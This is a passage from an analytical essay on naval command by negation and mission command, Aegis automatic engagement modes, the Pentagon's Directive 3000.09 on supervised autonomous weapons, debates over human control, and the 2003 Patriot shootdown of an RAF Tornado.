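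A little arithmetic shows how much a missing reply is worth. Suppose a fully informed superior would forbid a fraction *q* of a subordinate's decisions. Suppose also that in a fraction *c* of cases the report gets through and the veto gets back before it is too late. When the subordinate hears nothing, the chance that the superior would have forbidden the action is

*q*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *qc*).

| Actions the superior would forbid | Link works 90% of the time | Link works 50% of the time | No link |
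|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

With a link that works half the time, the superior's veto stops roughly half of the bad decisions. A subordinate who knows the superior's mind well enough to make only one bad decision in a hundred does better than that even with no link. Results in real fighting are probably worse than those in the table, because jamming should be heaviest near the enemy, where the decisions are hardest.

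When the link fails, a superior can control subordinates only through what he or she has already told them. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Maritime Operations* (JP 3-32) advises commanders to plan for lost links in advance, including how authority will pass down the chain. Under mission command, commanders go further by telling subordinates the operation's purpose and the result they want, a statement called the commander's intent, and leaving the method to them. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on mission command quotes a senior flag officer who in 2013 called a shared understanding of intent "a very powerful method of control".

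Composite warfare makes such a statement especially necessary. A ship out of contact loses all her warfare commanders, along with the officer in tactical command (OTC) or composite warfare commander (CWC) who would settle their competing claims on her. Her captain then has to settle those claims alone, and a list of functions does not show which one matters most that day.

### One idea or two

General Martin Dempsey, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in a 2012 white paper that the services' different terms for mission command, among them "command by negation", were "simply phrasing choices". Gary Luck, a retired general who advised joint commanders, cited the composite warfare structure as the Navy's example of the same approach. A footnote in the U.S. Navy's *Fleet Warfare* (2021) calls command by negation "a nuanced form of mission command" but adds that nobody has yet tested it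 in fleet warfare on a global scale.

The Joint Chiefs' current wording is looser than Dempsey's. They write that command by negation and mission command both matter when an enemy contests the radio spectrum, which suggests that the two are related but distinct.

Major Drew Schaub, an Army officer studying at the Naval War College, argued in *Mission Command and the United States Navy* (2017) that command by negation and mission command differ in kind. He judged them by the naval tactician Wayne Hughes's maxim that a fleet should "attack effectively first". Every report, question and answer between ships takes time, and Schaub thought the Navy's method added to that time while mission command reduced it.

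### Schaub's three comparisons

The historian Martin van Creveld held that an organization short of information can either process more of it or arrange to need less. Schaub argued that mission command does the second, because it pushes decisions down to people who can act on what they see, while command by negation does the first. In his view, a composite warfare commander relies on constant communication to build a better picture than any subordinate has, and that picture is the reason for overruling them.

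The U.S. Navy cites the same passage of van Creveld in *Fleet Warfare* but reaches the opposite conclusion, calling its own history with mission command a classic case of needing less information. Captain Doerr's plan for nearly silent first engagements partly supports the Navy, but it relied on fully written responses, a method that *Fleet Warfare* classes as "command by planning" and says tries to eliminate uncertainty. Schaub therefore has a point, though for a different reason from the one he gave.

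Schaub's second comparison used a Marine Corps manual that places methods of command on a spectrum from "mission-type" to "detailed", based on about 22 characteristics. Under mission command, he wrote, leaders prefer a decent plan now to a perfect one later, and units talk to their neighbors as well as their superiors. He put composite warfare near the detailed end because it formalizes decisions and runs communication up and down the hierarchy. His main evidence for centralized control was an "underlying requirement to seek approval", so the comparison depends on whether that claim is right.

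The third comparison sorts methods by how much detail their orders contain. Command and control specialists David Alberts and Richard Hayes had distinguished orders that give only the mission, orders that set objectives, and orders that prescribe the actions. They put the postwar US Navy in the middle group. Schaub kept it there but changed some of their ratings. He raised the need for updates from medium to very high, because modern ships depend on data from one another to find and hit targets. He lowered the competence required of subordinates, because automation and a superior with a veto now handle more of the tasks. The *Gettysburg* shootdown is hard to reconcile with the lower competence rating. The ship's captain had excellent automation and a superior with a veto, and the investigators still blamed his judgment and his team's proficiency.

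Even with those changes, the method falls between the extremes, which is a weaker finding than Schaub's conclusion that the Navy favors a detailed style of command.

### Permission on paper and in practice

Schaub's strongest charge is that command by negation implies a "default approval requirement for all action", which subordinates read as distrust. The Joint Chiefs' text does not support him, since it requires subordinates to report but never requires them to wait. In *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command*, Virgadamo (2019), a Navy lieutenant commander, agrees with Schaub that the two methods differ. He acknowledges that subordinates need no approval for defensive action, but adds that "defense is not initiative".

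Schaub's argument holds up better for attack than for defense. The OTC keeps strikes and landings under close control, so much of a fleet's attacking depends on that officer's decision. Higher headquarters plan and approve Tomahawk cruise missile strikes, and the launching ship is responsible only for the missile's safe flight over water. Schaub cared most about such attacks because he wanted the Navy to strike first.

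In the Solomon Islands in 1942, American destroyer captains needed the task force commander's permission to launch torpedoes, and the delay spoiled their aim. Captain Arleigh Burke later got authority to attack as soon as his radar found the enemy. At Cape St. George in November 1943, his squadron sank three Japanese ships without loss. The U.S. Navy presents this as a success for mission command, though Burke's ships also had better radar and more practice by then.

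Practice supports Schaub more than the doctrine's wording does. A superior who receives a running account of an action will have questions, and a subordinate who has answered them before will tend to wait for them the next time. Kikuchi reports that Kit de Angelis and Jason Garfield complained that a structure meant for command by negation had become a tool for micromanagement, with headquarters staffs sending ships "rudder and engine orders" by chat message. Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote in 2018 that most officers with a year in the fleet knew that mission command was not really the Navy's default. A reader who recalled the *Coral Sea* battle group of the 1980s commented under an article by Shafley that the Navy had "devolved" since then, and blamed better communications and a smaller fleet. These are opinions from people arguing a position, and nobody in the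 dispute has published a count of how often superiors intervene.

The charge of distrust is weaker, because a superior under mission command can also veto a subordinate's plan. Schaub himself noted that mission command leaves room for more detailed control when a commander needs it. One example is the June 1944 battle off Saipan, which the Navy uses to teach mission command. Admiral Raymond Spruance gave Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher wide discretion over the carriers and said he would issue general directives when necessary. The next night Mitscher proposed steaming west to attack the Japanese fleet at dawn, and Spruance refused because he wanted the carriers near the landing force.

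Schaub proposed removing the words "command by negation" from Navy doctrine, then selecting officers for initiative, training crews to fight without networks, and letting them learn from mistakes. His own historical example gives some reason to doubt the first step. In January 1941 Admiral Ernest King ordered the Atlantic Fleet to stop telling subordinates how to do their jobs, but almost two years later, at Guadalcanal, American admirals were still commanding in detail. Schaub concluded that King should have built his order into doctrine, but the example suggests at least as strongly that training matters more than the term doctrine uses.

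### Words for short orders

If a superior can speak to a ship only occasionally, the orders have to be short and the captain has to understand them exactly. Virgadamo thinks the Navy lacks the words for such orders. Under its doctrine, the air and missile defense commander (AMDC) is to "destroy, nullify, or reduce the effectiveness" of enemy threats, and the strike commander is to "destroy or neutralize" targets ashore. The word "or" implies that these are different tasks, but Navy doctrine doesn't define them. The Army and the Marine Corps do define such words. An enemy is *defeated*, for instance, when it has lost the means or the will to fight, so a commander might achieve this without sinking every ship, whereas an order to *destroy* the enemy could commit the same commander to a long battle of attrition.

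Virgadamo's main example is Admiral Halsey's departure from San Bernardino Strait during the Battle of Leyte Gulf. He argues that an order to *block*, a task the Marines define as denying the enemy access to an area, would have kept Halsey at the strait while leaving him free to attack ships that approached it.

The example is less clear than he makes it. Under Admiral Chester Nimitz's plan, if a chance arose to destroy a major part of the enemy fleet, "such destruction becomes the primary task", so Halsey could fairly claim to be following the plan. A defined verb would have helped only if Nimitz had first decided that covering the landing came before sinking carriers, and had written that down.

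The argument is stronger for groups of ships whose captains have never worked together. At Guadalcanal, ships had trouble coordinating because they interpreted the same signal differently. A dispersed fleet will often form groups from whatever ships are nearby, and their captains will have no shared habits to fill gaps in an order.

### Missiles that have to arrive together

Some naval writers think mission command itself is a poor fit for the war the Navy expects. Modern warships can shoot down many of the missiles that one attacker fires, so an attack works best when missiles from several ships arrive at once. Suppose a target's defenses can stop eight missiles in a salvo, and two American ships fire eight each. The defenders stop all sixteen if the salvos arrive separately, but only eight if they arrive together.

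Ships at different distances from a target have to coordinate their launches for their missiles to arrive together. If the missiles fly at 250 m/s, a ship 400 km away has to fire 800 seconds, or more than 13 minutes, before a ship 200 km away. A superior who only vetoes can't arrange this, because a veto can't start a second salvo at the right moment.

Robert Rubel, whom Kikuchi cites, concluded that missile combat calls for tight coordination over a network and that letting captains fight independently, as Nelson's did, may not work. Targets lie beyond a ship's own radar, and a headquarters ashore with satellites and drones may know more about a ship's surroundings than its captain does. For the same reasons, Dmitry Filipoff, a naval analyst, would give higher commanders the authority to fire antiship missiles. Captains would then be under command by approval for attacks, which gives the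 enemy a reason to concentrate on disrupting communications between them and their commanders.

Tom Clarity has suggested a way around this. Ships stay dispersed until a brief contact or their own sensors give them a target. The ship nearest the target then chooses the direction and time of the attack and fires first. Nearby ships follow its lead, while distant ones defend the attackers, a job that does not depend on the 13-minute head start. The plan requires captains to trust officers they may never have met. A veto could play almost no part in it, because the attack might be over before any superior heard of it.

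### Squadron staffs and submarines

Captain Shafley complains that the Navy uses destroyer squadron staffs too narrowly, and his complaint comes from the same problem. When the squadron staff is busy defending the carrier, a group that sends ships away to attack has few officers ready to command them. Shafley wants a staff of 40 to 45 people, about the present size, with six watch sections so that it can split between two places. It could work in the carrier, in a destroyer or ashore, and would have to prove in exercises at sea that it could do each.

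Shafley would loosen the composite structure but keep it. The squadron staff would still normally protect a carrier or other command ship as a warfare commander, with up to five ships. Its new job would be to lead a detached group under mission command, out of contact if necessary. He admits that he drew up the plan without considering resources. The plan's weakness is that ships would join a squadron only after training and leave it after the deployment, so the commander might hardly know the captains who had to guess his wishes. Captain Powers had wanted squadron commanders to keep the same ships long enough to need few messages, which matters more when communications are broken.

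*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an Australian Army Research Centre article, describes command by veto as mainly for defensive and routine actions, such as a set response to an incoming missile, when the commander is in the room or on the same radio circuit. Mission command is used when an enemy blocks communications or a unit goes silent. Submarine captains have always worked that way. In 1915 Lieutenant Henry Stoker chose his own targets when he took the Australian submarine *AE2* through the Dardanelles with orders to sink any minelayers he saw and then "run amok" among Turkish shipping.

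This division seems more useful than asking whether the terms are synonyms. If every outside radio has failed, a destroyer's captain can still veto a missile shot by an officer in the same control room, but the admiral can no longer veto the captain's decisions. An intermittent link is harder to handle because the captain needs to know which system applies. An order could settle this in advance, for example by authorizing attacks on identified enemy warships in a stated area after six hours without contact with the admiral.

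Such an order suits open war, but in a crisis it could start a war that nobody ashore had chosen, and the superior would be unable to rescind the order. Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College, has observed that command tends to become more centralized when the objectives are political or when mistakes would be intolerable. A ship shadowing a Chinese vessel during a crisis might have to hold fire except in self-defense, even if that meant missing an opportunity.

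### Doctrine in 2025 and 2026

Mission command has been the preferred approach in the Navy's general doctrine since 2020, partly because ships may lose their networks or choose not to transmit. The term "command by negation" remains in the joint maritime manual, which was still current in 2025, and in the footnote in *Fleet Warfare*.

The newest documents tend to use different language. On 15 January 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, announced the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4* (2026), a short message to the fleet titled "The Way We Fight". It describes battle groups and larger battle fleets that would include uncrewed vessels and operate under an "Enhanced Mission Command Framework". Neither "command by negation" nor "composite warfare" appears in it. This does not mean the Navy has repealed the doctrine, since the message is brief and sets broad direction, while the composite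 structure belongs in tactical manuals.

On 9 February, Caudle released a wider document on how the service organizes, trains and fights, according to the U.S. Navy's *Chief of Naval Operations Unveils “Fighting Instructions” at U.S. Naval War College* (2026). The next day he told a conference in San Diego that "communications will be disrupted" and that the enemy would try to isolate American forces, Janes reported. He offered the mission command framework as part of the answer.

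The framework bases a unit's autonomy on its "demonstrated situational competency", whereas under traditional command by negation the authority comes with the post. Under a graded system, a superior might have given the *Gettysburg* less freedom if someone had noticed how little the ship had trained with the group. But grading doesn't solve the problem of broken communications. A captain with a low grade and no working radio must either wait for an approval that cannot come or act without authority. The superior has to decide beforehand which the captain should do.

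### A test under jamming

The Navy has some evidence on silent, dispersed fleets, but it predates composite warfare. In the HAYSTACK and UPTIDE exercises between 1956 and 1972, ships spread out and limited their transmissions to hide from Soviet submarines and aircraft. Virgadamo reports that commanders relied on common doctrine and involved subordinates in the planning, so that they knew the objectives when the radios were silent. But the OTC and the scattered ships exchanged information poorly in one UPTIDE exercise, according to the report on it.

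A better test would run similar groups through the same scenarios, some under command by negation and some under mission orders. Umpires would cut the communications links at times the captains could not predict. This would also check Schaub's claim about approval. If captains held back after losing contact, although their orders allowed them to act, they would have been treating the rule as a requirement for permission. If they carried on, the doctrine would be working as written.

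The umpires should also count wrong targets, salvos that arrive together, and vetoes that arrive in time. Afterward, each admiral could review every decision made out of contact and mark the ones they would have forbidden. The share marked would measure *q*, on which the performance of a silent fleet depends. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 5 percent rate of bad decisions from a 2.5 percent rate takes about 900 decisions under each arrangement, so the Navy would need to pool results from many exercises.

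## Aegis automatic engagement and the US rule on supervised weapons

A captain who has lost contact with the admiral must rely on orders written earlier, but can still judge whether they fit the situation. The ship's computers can also follow such orders, but cannot make that judgment. Aegis is the radar, computer and missile system aboard most of the US Navy's large warships, including *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg*. In its automatic mode, it fires at any target that meets criteria the captain has approved, unless a crew member stops it.

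### How a captain instructs the ship

The American military began automating air defense because attackers were arriving too fast and in too great numbers for crews working by hand. CNAS (2021), a Washington research center, traces the push to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic air attack on the United States. The Navy installed the first development model of the Aegis radar in a test ship in 1973. The radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system that covers an engagement "from detection to kill".

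Crews instruct the system by entering rules into the ship's computers. They call these rules doctrine, a different sense of the word from the doctrine in publications such as the composite warfare manual. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Department of Defense specification for the manuals supplied with ships' combat systems, describes how crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats. It also requires the manuals to explain what the ship can and can't do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, partly to help officers write good doctrine.

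Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes Aegis automatic engagement in his book *Army of None* (2018). The captain approves doctrine statements that each link a kind of track to a response. A statement can define the track by anything the system measures, such as distance, direction, speed, altitude, and the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal.

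A captain's statement for catching sea-skimming missiles might cover any track within 40 km that is approaching the ship, gives no friendly reply, flies below 300 m and moves faster than 250 m/s. It would not have covered Iran Air Flight 655 or the first jet that *Gettysburg* shot at, because both were too high and too slow. Flight 655 was nearly 4,000 m up when *Vincennes* fired, and had been flying at about 185 m/s. The jet was at about 600 m and 154 m/s.

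The criteria would also exclude a missile that cruises high before diving, or one that flies slightly slower than the limit. A captain worried about those might drop the height limit and lower the speed to 140 m/s. Both aircraft would then have met the criteria if the cruiser had received no friendly reply from the jet. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment was malfunctioning that night. Every captain has to weigh the risk of missing a missile against the risk of engaging the wrong aircraft, and the automatic mode requires doing so before seeing the target.

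Aegis modes differ in who must act before the ship launches a missile. Public accounts disagree on how many settings lie between the extremes, but three are enough to show the range.

| Mode | What the crew does for each target | What happens if nobody acts | Closest rule of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Chooses the target and the weapon, and fires | No launch | The superior does the job personally |
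| Semiautomatic | Reviews the system's pairing of threat and weapon, and orders the shot | No launch | Command by approval |
| Automatic | Watches, and stops engagements it objects to | The system fires at tracks that meet the criteria | Command by negation |

Scharre calls the fully automatic setting "Auto-Special". In this setting, the crew can still prevent launches with a key-operated fire inhibit switch, order the system to hold fire, or turn off the statement causing the trouble. The switch does not affect a missile already in flight. The crew can make that missile miss only if it depends on a radar beam for guidance, by turning the beam away.

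The computers aboard *Vincennes* had the correct altitude and civil transponder code for Flight 655, and Captain Rogers turned the firing key himself. The anonymous web page *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, published by Artificial Weapons, makes a common mistake when it classes the airliner's destruction as a misidentification by an autonomous weapon.

### A program in the subordinate's place

Automatic engagement in Aegis closely resembles command by negation. A captain who approves a doctrine statement delegates a decision in advance, as an admiral does with an intentions message and a weapons status. Once the captain switches the mode on, the system acts unless the captain stops it.

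The program avoids some failings of human subordinates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want warfare commanders to act "without delay", but Major Schaub complained that human commanders hesitate because they expect their superior to have an opinion. The program acts without that hesitation. It also stops when someone turns the key, whereas calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard on the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown. It takes an aircraft's altitude from the radar, so a petty officer cannot mislead it by reporting a descent that no screen shows.

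An officer can recognize a reason to hold fire that the author of an automatic engagement statement did not foresee. Rogers held fire for ten miles past his announced line of 20 miles because the supposed F-14 was giving off no radar signals, although the delay did not save the airliner. A statement set to engage at 20 miles would have engaged at that distance unless its author had included radar signals among the criteria.

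Captain Hodges, on the *Gettysburg*, called his chain of command because the reassignment of returning jets worried him. Designers can make a weapon system request permission in specified circumstances, and Aegis's semiautomatic mode requires it for every engagement. But they can't easily make a system raise a concern about a situation that nobody anticipated.

Automatic engagements are easier to explain afterward than manual ones in some ways and harder in others. Rear Admiral Fogarty's investigators found the computer recordings from *Vincennes* far more reliable than the crew's memories, and the log of an automatic engagement should show exactly which criteria a track met. To learn why anyone thought those criteria sensible, an investigator has to ask the captain, who may have approved the doctrine statement weeks earlier with different waters in mind.

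The captain also answers for the result. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, autonomy lets a commander "delegate control to a machine while maintaining command". The commander can give the machine authority but remains responsible for its use. NATO has the same rule for an officer in tactical command (OTC) and his subordinates, but delegation between people works differently in practice. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the investigators could judge the admiral's staff, the captain and the watch team separately. When a program fires, the chain has one fewer person who could have refused and who might have been more careful because of a possible inquiry.

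Automation also raises the rate of fire without shortening the supervisor's reaction time, and the number of wrong shots before a veto takes effect is roughly the rate multiplied by that time. If a badly written statement matched friendly aircraft returning to a carrier and the system began a new engagement every 10 seconds, a supervisor who took 25 seconds to understand and decide would stop it after the third launch. The crew of the *Gettysburg* fired their second missile about 40 seconds after the first, so the same supervisor could have stopped them after one.

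An admiral's veto is even weaker over a ship in automatic mode. The key is aboard the ship, so the admiral has to reach the captain, who has to stop the system. The admiral would do better to settle beforehand when captains may use the mode. A change of weapons status also needs care. If the admiral goes from "weapons free" to "weapons tight", an officer who hears the order will apply it to the next aircraft, but a doctrine statement written for "free" presumably stays the same until somebody changes it.

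### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rule for such weapons is Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with the current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). That was still the latest revision as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

President Trump then ordered another update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to revise the directive and required it to review the text every year afterward. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the signing to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it, and this section describes the 2023 provisions.

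The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. Aegis in automatic mode meets that definition, even when a sailor is ready to switch it off. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

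The definition of supervision requires designers to give the operator the ability to step in before *unacceptable* damage occurs, so a weapon could fire one or more wrong shots and still qualify. It sets no minimum time for stepping in. A system that leaves its operator three seconds and one that leaves three minutes are both operator-supervised, as long as somebody judges the likely damage acceptable.

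The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 version keeps that approach. A captain can exercise this judgment by writing a good doctrine statement and choosing when to switch it on.

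"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon, the time available and the surroundings. That reason is fair, but the vagueness also makes the standard nearly impossible to violate.

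The rule's more specific requirements are more demanding. Systems must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Operators must have an easily understood display, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must test the weapons against realistic enemies and certify that operators know the weapons' limits.

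### The exemption for defense

Autonomous weapons normally need two rounds of approval from senior Pentagon officials. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. In the second round, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

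Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they engage only "materiel" targets, in local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very fast or in overwhelming numbers. The exemption covers weapons that defend occupied installations or crewed platforms, and another clause extends it to weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

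Aegis in automatic mode fits this exemption almost exactly, though the directive does not name Aegis. The exemption allows "networked defense" of other platforms, so it covers a cruiser shooting down missiles aimed at the carrier as well as one defending itself. Aegis also entered service decades before the first directive, and the senior review applies to weapons about to enter development or service. The 2023 revision added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need the review. Breaking Defense reports that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

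The exemption depends on how a force uses the weapon. Regional commanders need senior approval to employ a system outside the exempt uses. The exemption would cover a captain who put Aegis in automatic mode to intercept incoming missiles, but it would seem not to cover one who used the same mode to attack aircraft that were no threat to the force. Other requirements still apply to exempt systems, including testing, a legal review, the rules of engagement, and a written record of why the system needs no senior approval.

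The limit to "materiel" rules out weapons that select people as targets, but it is less protective than it sounds. The directive takes the word from the military's own dictionary, where it covers equipment of every kind, so a crewed aircraft plausibly counts. If so, the limit would not prevent an automatic system from mistaking a friendly Super Hornet for an enemy aircraft and firing on it.

The exemption gives the lightest review to weapons facing time-critical attacks, on the condition that an operator supervises them. But these attacks leave the operator the least time to veto an engagement, so supervision is least useful against them. An 800 m/s missile at the radar horizon, for example, leaves about 20 seconds to fire.

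The Pentagon has good reasons to permit automatic defense at sea, but they depend mainly on the engagement criteria and the decision to switch the mode on, rather than on the operator's veto. A ship that waits for a person may be lost with everyone aboard, few other things over open water look like a sea-skimming missile, and the Navy has operated Aegis since the 1980s. The captain can also keep the mode off until an attack is likely. The operator with the key is there mostly to stop a malfunction from continuing.

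### Armed boats and aircraft with nobody aboard

The same rule applies to weapons on uncrewed vessels and aircraft that are far from their supervisor. Captain George Galdorisi, who as a commander in 1986 had written about warfare commanders quarreling over destroyers, took up the subject after he retired. He started from a position closer to command by approval than to command by negation. *Designing Autonomous Systems for Warfighters* (Galdorisi, 2016) is subtitled "Keeping Humans in the Loop". In *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ*, Galdorisi and Volner noted growing concern about how much autonomy armed systems should have. They proposed using artificial intelligence to give warfighters "augmented intelligence", which suggests that the machine advises and a person decides.

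*Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, published by the maritime security forum CIMSEC, discusses how Navy leaders will need to change their mindset to use autonomous platforms to their full potential, and describes that change in terms of mission command. Defense Media Network's *The Dark Side of Unmanned Systems Autonomy* focuses on how much autonomy is too much, which it calls arguably the most important question in the field.

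The clearest proposal to control armed aircraft by veto comes from Anduril, an American defense manufacturer. It has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and describes teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single human operator. As Just Security explains, the drone could carry out a whole mission by itself while the operator watched and stepped in if something went wrong. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target, so the drone's users had chosen command by approval even though its design permits command by negation.

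A change of procedure can switch a system between approval and negation without new hardware. The choice depends on whether one operator can follow several drones. If each of eight drones proposes a target once every two minutes, the operator has 15 seconds for each target. When the operator falls behind, the drones wait under approval but attack the unreviewed targets under negation.

An operator at an Aegis console can stop a launch without a radio, but the operator of an armed boat 200 km away needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Under the Pentagon's definitions, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even after a "failure", and the glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. If one reads these two definitions together, an armed boat that keeps choosing targets after it loses contact with its operator is no longer operator-supervised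 and loses the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels. To keep the exemption, the boat would have to stop firing when the link drops, so an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming the link.

A captain under command by negation has the opposite instruction, to carry on when the radio fails. The difference makes sense if one trusts a captain more than a program to recognize when orders no longer fit. The Navy therefore can't simply apply command by negation to uncrewed ships and keep the benefit it values most.

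One solution is for a person to choose the targets before the link fails, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. Just Security's article illustrates the weakness of this approach with a tank formation that aircraft spot 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. By then the tanks have scattered, and it is uncertain whether a lone tank nearby is one the commander selected. Rear Admiral Less's agreement in 1988 similarly became outdated within three minutes.

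Some officers expect automation to bring closer control from above instead. Simonetti and Tripodi argue in a Marine Corps University journal that better technology may tempt political and strategic leaders to bypass their staffs and override lower commanders, and may end mission command. A link that is good enough for supervising a distant drone also lets a headquarters control the drone directly.

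The organization that will have to settle such questions is still being formed. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The reported text covers dates, personnel and legal authority, but how the new command's boats would answer to a carrier group's warfare commanders remains open.

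### Control, judgment and the campaign for a treaty

Recent US policy treats the ability to correct a machine as control. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is command by negation in civilian language. Neither the memorandum nor the directive sets a time within which the correction must be possible. The memorandum also denies suppliers a veto by requiring that no company be able to disable, or prevent the use of, an AI system that the military depends on.

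Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations observed that accountability under this policy stays within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Horowitz oversaw the policy's 2023 revision at the Pentagon. Congress may add a legal framework. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with provisions that stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

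Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic criticized the revised directive soon after it appeared. They objected that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and they wanted the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. They also objected to relying on policy at all, and called for national law and a new treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch has questioned the veto itself since 2012, counting a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter.

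In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, along with any designed to attack people. It fears that users who cannot predict what a weapon will strike cannot protect civilians or obey the law, and it thinks that leaving decisions over life and death to software is wrong in itself. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kind of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present, and would require supervision that lets people intervene and switch them off in time.

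The Pentagon's definition does not include the words "in time". An Aegis ship automatically engaging missiles in mid-ocean probably satisfies most of the Red Cross's limits, because the targets are military objects, the engagement is short, and few civilians are nearby. In the Strait of Hormuz, with an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas, automatic engagement would seem to break the limit on civilians regardless of how alert the crew were.

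In October 2023 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General jointly urged governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments have not agreed on one. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" at the UN expert group on these weapons in September 2025, but Australia did not join them. Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care". According to Just Security, the talks had made modest progress by July 2026 but missed their core goals, partly because governments disagree about how to define a lethal autonomous weapon.

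For supervised weapons, it matters whether a rule requires *judgment* or *control*. A government can argue that a captain used judgment in approving a doctrine statement, even if nobody could have stopped the shot that followed. It is harder to argue that he had control of that shot, unless control includes setting the criteria and choosing when to switch the system on. The states that want a treaty have not said how many seconds an operator would need to have control.

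## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: operators who could stop the launch

When American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, the US Army protected them from missiles with Patriot, a ground-based system whose computers can choose targets and fire while soldiers supervise. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles had shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery from radar screens in a truck. Their battalion's command center, the Information and Coordination Central, oversees several batteries. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot has semiautomatic and automatic modes much like those of Aegis, and the soldiers are on the loop in automatic mode. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

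John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where a computer has more chances to misidentify objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for an operator to direct step by step. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war "very full of itself", in Hawley's words, and came to rely on the automatic mode.

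There were more warnings in the weeks before the invasion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004), a Texas television reporter's account of his time with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, describes radar screens that displayed friendly aircraft as enemy missiles and showed missile tracks where nothing was flying. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the command center's door and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

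### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq as the second aircraft of a pair. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew fired, and their missile killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

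The RAF's board of inquiry traced the anti-radiation missile label to the criteria in Patriot's computer. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

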